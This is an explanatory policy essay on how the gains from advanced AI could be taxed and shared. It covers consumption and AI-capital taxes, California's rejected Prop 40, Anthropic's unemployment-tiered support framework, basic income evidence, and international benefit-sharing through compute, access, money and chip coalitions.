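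Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue while people are still the ones consuming what AI produces. A permanent 25% tax on spending works like a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth, because both leave people able to buy a fifth less. A spending tax does not penalize saving. Nearly every rich country except the United States could collect it through an existing national value-added tax. Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so a fair version would need to return some of the money as equal payments.

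A consumption tax would raise little if AI systems, or a few owners who already had everything they wanted, reinvested most of what the economy produced. For that more distant case, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the AI capital itself every year. In their simplest model, the best tax rate is about 4% a year, the rate at which people discount the future. If the capital grew by 20% a year before tax, a 10% tax would raise more at first, but after about fifteen years a 4% tax would raise more each year because it would leave more capital to grow. The 4% figure is sensitive to the model's assumptions, and the best rate rises to about 11% if extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer.

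Taxes on robots or compute discourage investment that could make everyone richer, so Korinek and Lockwood would save most of them for that later stage. They accept one reason to act sooner, that such taxes can steer companies toward technology that helps workers instead of replacing them, but it no longer applies once machines can do nearly all jobs better than people. A compute tax might also slow the race, but a country that adopted one alone would push data centers abroad.

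Korinek and Lockwood would tax only final customers for AI use, as a value-added tax does. An employer that replaced its clerks with AI would then pay no tax on the AI, though its customers would pay if the tax also covered what it sold. A fixed charge per token would quickly go out of date as prices changed. A charge of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10 but 50% to a price of $2. Setting the tax as a percentage of the price would avoid this. Anthropic, whose advisory council includes Korinek, says such taxes deserve serious study even though they would reduce its profits.

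### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of people with more than $1 billion. It would have applied to about 200 people, and its supporters estimated that it would raise around $100 billion over five years (ABC News, *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects*, 2026). A health workers' union proposed it after federal cuts to health funding, and 90% of the money would have gone to health care. The tax was not specific to AI, but many of the fortunes it targeted came from technology.

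The main group against Prop 40, California's proposed 5% billionaire tax, raised $333.1 million, including $102 million from Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Opponents outspent supporters by more than 10 to 1, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). The donations made financial sense for the donors, since $333.1 million is about a third of a percent of what the tax was supposed to raise. With 83% of the votes counted, 53.8% were against the measure, according to Inquisitr's *California voters reject Prop 40's 5% billionaire tax, AP projects* (2026).

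Voters had other reasons to reject the measure. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, warned that billionaires could leave the state, which would cost California their future income tax. The measure was meant to prevent this by taxing any billionaire who had lived there on January 1, 2026, but the California Budget & Policy Center expected a court challenge. According to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*, all of the state's 19 million income tax filers would also have had to declare whether they were worth more than $1 billion.

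The result is modest evidence that rich people can block a tax on their wealth, but not easily. About 46% of voters supported the tax despite a very lopsided campaign against it. The union plans to try again in 2028. A national tax would be harder to escape by moving, but it is unclear whether the US Constitution allows the federal government to tax wealth directly.

### Support that grows with unemployment

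In its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) matches its proposals to the severity of job losses:

| Unemployment rate | What Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, and tax credits for companies that move workers to new roles |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments for people whose benefits run out, and rules to slow the loss of jobs |
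| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, more public jobs in fields such as care and teaching, and research on new taxes and basic income |

For comparison, Gizmodo notes that American unemployment peaked at 25% in 1933. The rules to slow job losses would have to bind every company because, Anthropic argues, a company acting alone would lose its market to the others. Developers want common limits on the AI race for the same reason.

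The unemployment rate can miss people who give up looking for work. If 5 million of 100 million workers are unemployed, the rate is 5%. If another 5 million lose their jobs and stop looking, the rate rises only to 5.3%, although twice as many people are without work. In the harshest scenario from Dynan and colleagues, unemployment rises by two percentage points, which would leave the United States well short of Anthropic's second level. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, workforce participation and the labor share, but doesn't say what levels should trigger help.

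The framework is much more specific about support than about who would pay for it. For the worst case, it lists higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as possibilities, but Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". Amodei, its chief executive, wrote the same month that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a basic income. Neither he nor the company named a rate. OpenAI has offered research grants of up to $100,000 for work that builds on its own policy ideas.

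### Wage insurance and capital accounts

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Until 2022, an American program did this for workers aged 50 or older who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, paying half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Under that formula, someone who went from $60,000 to $40,000 a year would get $10,000 a year. Because the payments start only when the person takes a new job, they reward going back to work.

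One study found that the American wage insurance program raised employment in the short run. Anthropic reports that the program paid for itself through savings on unemployment benefits and extra income tax, but that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. It would be difficult to limit the insurance to workers displaced by AI, since an employer may lay off staff because of AI, weak sales and high interest rates all at once. More importantly, wage insurance does nothing for someone who cannot find a job at any wage.

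Universal capital accounts would give each person their own investments. The United States government already opens such accounts for children at birth. Anthropic wants to extend them to all working-age adults, starting with young people and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and to let companies or the government add shares in AI companies.

These accounts need decades to grow. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $2,400 in 18 years and $24,000 in 65 years, but only $1,160 in three years. An account that paid out 5% of its balance each year would have to hold $300,000 to provide $15,000. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts cannot make up for job losses that come soon. People who are allowed to sell their shares may also sell them early or invest badly, but a ban on selling may make them feel that they don't own anything.

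### What cash trials can and cannot tell us

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest. A 25% tax on all consumption would raise about that much if people kept buying the same amount. Someone who spent $60,000 a year would pay $15,000 in tax and get it back, while people who spent less would gain and people who spent more would lose. So much less than $5 trillion would move from richer to poorer people.

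Replacing existing benefits with a basic income would be cheaper than adding one on top of them, but it could hurt the people who need help most. With a basic income of $15,000, a disabled person who now gets $25,000 in benefits would lose $10,000, while a healthy childless adult who now gets nothing would gain $15,000.

Critics often worry that people would stop working. In a large American trial, the economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Results released in 2024 showed that the first group worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group and earned about $1,500 less a year, not counting the payments. This is a real drawback, but most people kept working. Dynan and colleagues describe the effects in this and other research as modest to moderate.

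Such trials provide little evidence about a world without much paid work. The recipients knew the money would end, and they lived in an economy full of jobs. The payments came from outside funding, so the trial did not test the taxes a national program would need. It also couldn't show whether landlords would raise rents if everyone had an extra $1,000 a month. If machines did most jobs, a slight drop in how much people worked would hardly matter, and the important unknowns would be whether the payments lasted and how people spent their time.

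People may value work for more than the money. In an experiment in a refugee camp, having a job improved people's well-being more than cash alone did, and two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to work temporarily without pay. In a survey of 12,000 Americans, 67% thought a future in which robots did most jobs would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. When asked how people should get an income in such a world, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose a universal payment.

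Evidence from retirement partly answers this worry. Germans who had been unemployed for a long time became much more satisfied with life when they retired, even though they were not working before or after. The researchers concluded that they felt better because society does not expect retired people to work. If that is right, some of the harm of joblessness comes from stigma, and could fade if not working became normal. Governments could also keep people in work by funding care jobs or subsidizing wages. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, raises the possibility of large negative tax rates, under which the government would add to workers' pay instead of taxing it.

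### Tax the gains later, or fix claims now?

The case for waiting is that nobody knows what AI will do, so a government that built a tax around one forecast could easily tax the wrong thing. In July, the Federal Reserve's Barr saw little evidence of job losses across the whole economy. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes scenarios in which AI doubles the normal rate of growth and unemployment stays within its historical range. Amodei's public forecasts have also shifted. Fortune (2026) reported that in May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people could expand the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive, but in June he again warned of lasting job loss.

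Ordinary taxes also adjust by themselves to some extent, since a profit tax collects more when AI companies earn more. In the example at the start, where the economy and costs both double, raising the tax on capital income from 15% to 30% would close the gap. That rate is close to the 28% that Dynan and colleagues estimate the richest fifth already pay on unusually high corporate profits and gains from existing assets. Without growth, the rate would have to be 41%, which would be much harder to collect from capital that can move abroad.

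The opposing view is that a government may be unable to raise the rate by the time it needs to. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that people who lose their economic power to AI will lose their political power too, so they need to own capital before that happens. California's vote is consistent with this worry, and the winners from powerful AI could be far richer than today's billionaires. Gamage adds the more practical argument that governments should start early because they will have the least room to experiment once their revenue is falling.

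An early tax can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose it does $100 billion of damage to investment, while having no tax when one was needed would cost the public $5 trillion. The early tax is worthwhile if it raises the chance of having a tax in time by more than two percentage points. It would not raise that chance if the winners could repeal an old tax as easily as they could block a new one.

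Passing a law is usually harder than blocking one, which favors acting early. But Congress can change taxes with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, and it passed large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025. Benefits that people already receive are often harder to remove. Dynan and colleagues point to Social Security, the public pension system, which is politically well protected because workers believe they have earned it. By the same logic, capital accounts in millions of people's names should be safer than a tax whose revenue goes into the general budget.

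A government could also pass a law now that takes effect only under certain conditions. For example, the law could raise the tax on capital gains by one percentage point for every point that the labor share fell below a set level, and use the money for equal payments. It would cost almost nothing if job losses stayed small, and the winners would have to repeal it rather than just block a new law. It would still be easier to repeal than Social Security, because nobody would receive a check from it until the tax took effect.

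## How could countries without frontier developers get a share?

An American tax on AI profits would pay for American schools and unemployment benefits. A call-center worker in Manila who lost her job to an AI system built in California would have no claim on that money. National wealth funds and basic incomes also help only the citizens of the country that sets them up. Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China, which have almost all the frontier developers.

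### Where the chips and the revenue are

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies mainly on customs records. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Together, these figures give a rough idea of the gap:

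| | Share of AI compute | People | People per H100-equivalent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 72% | 340 million | 28 |
| China | 10% | 1.4 billion | 820 |
| Everyone else | 18% | 6.4 billion | 2,100 |

The last row includes rich countries such as Japan and Germany, so the figure for Malawi would be much worse. Other countries also control less compute than they host. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The owner of a data center in Malaysia may pay for electricity there but decide from Seattle who uses the chips.

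China's share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The gap between the United States and China is smaller for computing of all kinds. The United States has 46% of global capacity and China has 21%, according to an engineer quoted in Li's *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026).

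AI revenue is even more concentrated than AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A few other places profit because the developers depend on them. Taiwan is the clearest case, since its company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

### Lost exports and scarce chips

Many poorer countries earn foreign money by doing office work for richer ones. In the Philippines, call centers and similar businesses employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned around $38 billion. If AI did half of that work at a fifth of the price, the Philippines would lose $19 billion a year. The AI companies would receive $3.8 billion, and the clients, mostly in rich countries, would save the other $15.2 billion.

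The Philippine government could recover little of this through taxes. Even if countries taxed AI companies where their customers are, as David Gamage proposes, the revenue would go to the United States, because most of the call centers' clients are there. Governments that tax American technology companies on local sales also risk retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

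AI could help poorer countries too. A village without a doctor may gain more from cheap medical advice than a city full of specialists, and a Filipino company could use AI to serve more clients with the same staff. But better medical advice would not replace lost wages, and clients who can buy AI directly may not need the Filipino company.

American export controls are meant to hold back China, and so far they have. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Controls can also affect countries that aren't US rivals. A rule issued in January 2025 would have capped sales of advanced chips to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it four months later.

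For most poor countries, price is probably a bigger obstacle than the law. In 2026, companies could not make AI chips fast enough to meet demand, according to the think-tank report *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (CNAS, 2026). Scarce chips go to whoever can pay most, and OpenAI can pay more than a university in Ethiopia.

### Three routes

Countries could share the resources for making AI, access to finished AI systems, or the money AI earns. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) compare these routes in detail in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for GovAI.

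| What is shared | Who pays | What reaches the recipient | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, training and data | Governments, charities or cloud companies | The means to build or adapt AI | Someone trains a dangerous model |
| Access to AI systems | Developers, through lower prices, or governments, through subsidies | Cheap or free use of AI | Someone uses AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons |
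| Money | AI companies or taxpayers | Cash, public services or dividends | Low, though money can buy chips |

A compute program could work like CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members share machines that few of them could afford alone. Renting 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $175 million a year. A group of countries could easily afford that, but while chips are scarce, other users would have to go without them. The recipients would also need reliable electricity and skilled people. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there.

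Ten thousand chips are also enough to train a dangerous model. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they could train a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about ten months. Dennis and colleagues therefore see advantages in lending time on cloud computers instead of shipping chips. The cloud company can check whether a customer seems to be training a very large model and cut off anyone who breaks the rules.

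People in most countries can already use finished AI systems. In January 2025, ChatGPT was available in all but seven UN member states, and many models are free to download. Dennis and colleagues accept that this access may make some benefit-sharing unnecessary. But heavier use was expensive. A $20 monthly subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Processing a million tokens and producing another million with a leading Anthropic model cost $18, or 17% of monthly output per person in Ethiopia. Prices for the same quality have fallen a lot since then, although the newest systems use many more tokens.

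Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do. Suppose it costs $4 a month to serve a subscriber, and a developer offers its $20 subscription for $5 in Ethiopia. A million new subscribers would add $1 million a month in profit. But if 70,000 American subscribers disguised their location to get the Ethiopian price, the developer would lose slightly more than that. A subsidy could cover the loss, but the government that paid for it would probably favor its own country's companies.

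Lower prices do not help people who are offline. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. In one study of the region, 47% of city residents had access, compared with 12% of rural residents. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet connections and AI tools for specific jobs, such as advising farmers. These are useful under almost any forecast and would not help terrorists much.

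Money is the most flexible of the three and the only one that would directly replace the call-center worker's wages. Sanders's proposed fund would pay out about $350 billion a year, or $1,030 per American. Shared among everyone on Earth, the same sum would come to $43 each. If it all went to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get $500, more than half of what someone at the poverty line of $2.15 a day lives on in a year.

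Governments have a poor record of sending that kind of money abroad. The UN's target for foreign aid is 0.7% of national income, and only five of 31 rich countries exceeded it in 2023. The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025. Dennis and colleagues suggest an international fund that would own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to people around the world. Like a national fund, it would pay most when AI companies did well. No government has offered to buy the shares.

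The best mix depends on how capable AI becomes. If AI remains a tool that makes skilled workers more productive, training and compute could help a country build its own industries. If AI can soon do nearly all work, local skills will matter less. Windfall Trust's *The Case for a Global Push* argues that the main challenge would then be to guarantee poorer countries access to the technology and redistribute the wealth it creates.

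### Would sharing make countries more dependent?

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025), Wiaterek and Snoeij expect benefit-sharing to strengthen the United States and China. Both countries have reason to use it as they use foreign aid, to win allies and customers. Poorer countries would then have to choose a side and would gain little influence over how companies build AI.

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways sharing could become coercive. A powerful country could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise spread by itself, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could share generously at first and threaten to stop once the recipient relied on the technology.

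Suppose a government saves $200 million a year by using a subsidized foreign AI system in its tax offices and hospitals, and lets its old staff go. Losing the system in the first month would cost it little more than the expected savings. If it lost the system five years later, it might have to spend $1 billion rebuilding its tax offices and hospitals. The supplier could then demand concessions worth up to $1 billion, and the government would still be better off giving in.

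Sharing AI is safer when the provider can cut off access, but a cloud company that can stop a terrorist from using its chips can also stop a whole country. A country with its own copy of an open-weight model can't be cut off this way, but nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. No design avoids this conflict completely, so the right choice depends on what the AI can do. For example, developers can release the weights of a model that translates farming advice into Hausa, but they should not release the weights of one that can design viruses.

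In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, published by an Oxford research group, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile access with safety by combining three aims: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Wiaterek and Snoeij both co-wrote the framework, so it is partly an answer to their own criticism. It makes security one of the terms of sharing, whereas the GovAI report treats security mainly as a risk of sharing.

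*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), from the same Oxford group, makes more concrete proposals. It suggests a public infrastructure for AI, modeled on India's UPI, a payment system that many banks and apps share. Countries would get open models, data in many languages and some computing time, and could adapt the models for their own schools and clinics. Patent pools have helped poorer countries get cheaper medicines, and could also make AI techniques cheaper for them.

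Such a system would make threats less effective. If the government in the example kept an open-weight model ready, even one a year behind the foreign model, losing its supplier would make its services somewhat worse but wouldn't close its offices. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) want the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, to go further and establish enforceable guarantees of lasting access. This would require someone able to enforce a guarantee against the United States.

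However, refusing shared AI does not make a country independent. Its companies and ministries will probably buy the same systems at full price, and the supplier can still cut them off. The danger of dependence is therefore a better reason to seek fallbacks, long contracts and the freedom to use several suppliers than to refuse shared AI.

### What three earlier bargains delivered

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and were to receive help with it, and the five recognized nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament.

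Fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The treaty explains only part of this, since American protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb.

The bargain has done less for the recipients. The International Atomic Energy Agency's main fund for helping countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy has roughly €100 million a year, or less than €700,000 for each of some 150 countries. The nuclear powers never disarmed, and Dennis and colleagues note that the lasting inequality has caused growing resentment. India never signed the treaty, but nuclear suppliers agreed in 2008 to trade with it anyway, because the United States wanted it as a partner.

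Belfield would apply the same exchange to AI by allowing advanced chips only into countries with certified safety rules. Peaceful and dangerous uses would be harder to tell apart than they are with uranium, though. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and most power stations use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while bombs need about 90%. The same AI chips can run a hospital's software and help design a weapon on the same day.

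The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set rules for sharing the minerals of the deep seabed before anyone had exploited them. It declared them the "common heritage of mankind" and required any company that wanted to mine to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority would then choose one to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise. This discouraged the company from offering a worthless site, because it might end up with that one itself.

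Rich countries objected to other parts of the plan, especially limits on production and a duty to hand over mining technology. They removed both in a 1994 agreement, but the United States still did not join. By mid-2025, the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts but had not agreed on rules for commercial mining, so there were no royalties to share. In April 2025, Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine the international seabed under American law.

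High costs also delayed seabed mining, so politics was not the only reason the money never came. But the case weakens Bostrom's hope that countries will accept sharing if they agree on it before they know who will win, because the United States could already see in 1982 that its companies were among the most likely to win.

The World Health Organization's framework for pandemic flu has delivered more. In 2007, Indonesia was withholding samples of a deadly bird flu because an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might never get. Under a 2011 agreement, countries send their flu viruses to a shared network of laboratories. Manufacturers that use the network together pay $28 million a year and sign contracts that promise vaccines or other supplies in a pandemic. The WHO expects to get about 10% of future pandemic flu vaccines through these contracts.

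The yearly payments have supported laboratories and training, but the vaccine promise is untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. The agreement did not cover COVID-19, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. WHO members adopted a broader pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the rules for exchanging samples and vaccines to a later annex. Wiaterek and Snoeij judge that benefit-sharing in global health has generally fallen short.

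Indonesia got a hearing because it had something the manufacturers needed, and countries without frontier developers have some bargaining power over AI companies too. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025 and could ask for computing capacity and training in return for access to its customers. Other countries can offer minerals, cheap electricity or sites for data centers. A country with none of these would have to bargain as part of a group or rely on other countries' generosity.

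### What exists in late 2026

The United Nations has mostly set up bodies and meetings to study and discuss AI. An independent scientific panel of 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026 (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026). In July, governments and companies met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed "capacity" among four priorities there, along with safety, human rights and transparency (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). Later that month in Shanghai, he warned that AI could widen global inequality if countries did not cooperate (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026).

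Most of the known sums are promises or requests:

| Program | Sum | What the sum means |
|---|---:|---|
| US Export-Import Bank, 2020 to 2023 | Nearly $8 million | Financing approved for buyers of American AI |
| Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners, 2023 | $100 million | Commitment to AI projects in Africa |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | $100 million | Pledge for training and access |
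| Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company, in Kenya, 2024 | $1 billion | Announced package of digital investments |
| Global Fund on AI, 2026 | $3 billion | Request by Guterres |

None of these figures shows how much money has reached anyone. Even the Export-Import Bank's sum is for financing it has approved, and the bank exists to help American companies sell their products. The largest American technology companies were forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend $3 billion, the amount Guterres asked for, in less than two days.

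The G20, a group of large rich and developing economies, adopted explicitly nonbinding principles on AI in 2019 (Bennett School, 2025). The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 have come closer to addressing how countries could share AI's benefits. The latest, which India hosted in February 2026, included a working group on "democratizing AI resources." Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, but its commitments are voluntary.

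Poorer countries often have no part in writing the rules either. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of seven major AI agreements and initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

The United States and China, the two leading countries, offer different things. In July 2025, Trump ordered a program to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to finished applications. This sales program may bring good technology to countries that can pay. China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatories, according to Mills. China's larger contribution so far is probably its open-weight models, which its companies publish for commercial reasons and which anyone can use without joining the organization.

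But China has few advanced chips to spare. Countries that choose Chinese models may still want American-designed chips to run them, so the US government can influence those countries too.

### A coalition of democracies

Amodei wants democracies to use that control over chips to build a coalition. Members would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, defend each other against AI-enabled attacks, and coordinate their response if AI caused mass unemployment. Shared rules for approving medicines could bring drugs developed with AI to patients sooner, including in developing countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

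Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and protect their own citizens from it. This condition makes sense because a government could use shared chips to watch and silence its opponents. Amodei hopes other countries will adopt the coalition's standards as membership becomes "more and more attractive" and staying outside less so.

The plan describes members' obligations to each other in much more detail than how much poor members would receive. A country could meet every condition and still be unable to afford the chips it was allowed to buy. Amodei suggests coordinating efforts to bring AI's benefits to developing countries, but he does not propose a budget or a formula for dividing the gains.

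It could also be hard to keep conditions about safety apart from conditions about loyalty. Suppose Indonesia secured its data centers, banned dangerous models and protected civil liberties, but kept buying Chinese equipment. If the coalition refused to admit it, the conditions would cover not only how countries use AI but also whether they side with the United States. Amodei says members would keep full authority over their own affairs, but they would also have to deny chips to adversaries, and many countries do not regard China as an adversary.

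A rival offer from China could help countries that have not yet chosen a side, since each side would have to improve its terms. This advantage would shrink once a country's hospitals and ministries depended on one side's technology. Countries that neither side needed would get little from the competition.

Excluding China might also make the race more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race between two countries in which guaranteeing the runner-up a large share of the gains removes the pressure to deploy unsafe AI. A coalition that promises to leave its main rival far behind adds to that pressure. Amodei would reply that a repressive government with powerful AI is one of the worst dangers, and that a large lead would give democracies more room to be careful. Dennis and colleagues describe a middle course in which the United States, if it gained a dominant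 lead, might share some benefits with its competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe.

Citizens of the countries excluded from a strict coalition would have the most to lose. Those in autocracies did not choose their rulers, and some might be poorer than anyone inside the coalition. The reasons for withholding chips from their governments do not apply to malaria drugs, crop forecasts or cash sent to people's phones. A coalition could make access to chips and the most capable models conditional on meeting its standards and still offer these benefits to everyone, although some governments would try to take the cash or block it.
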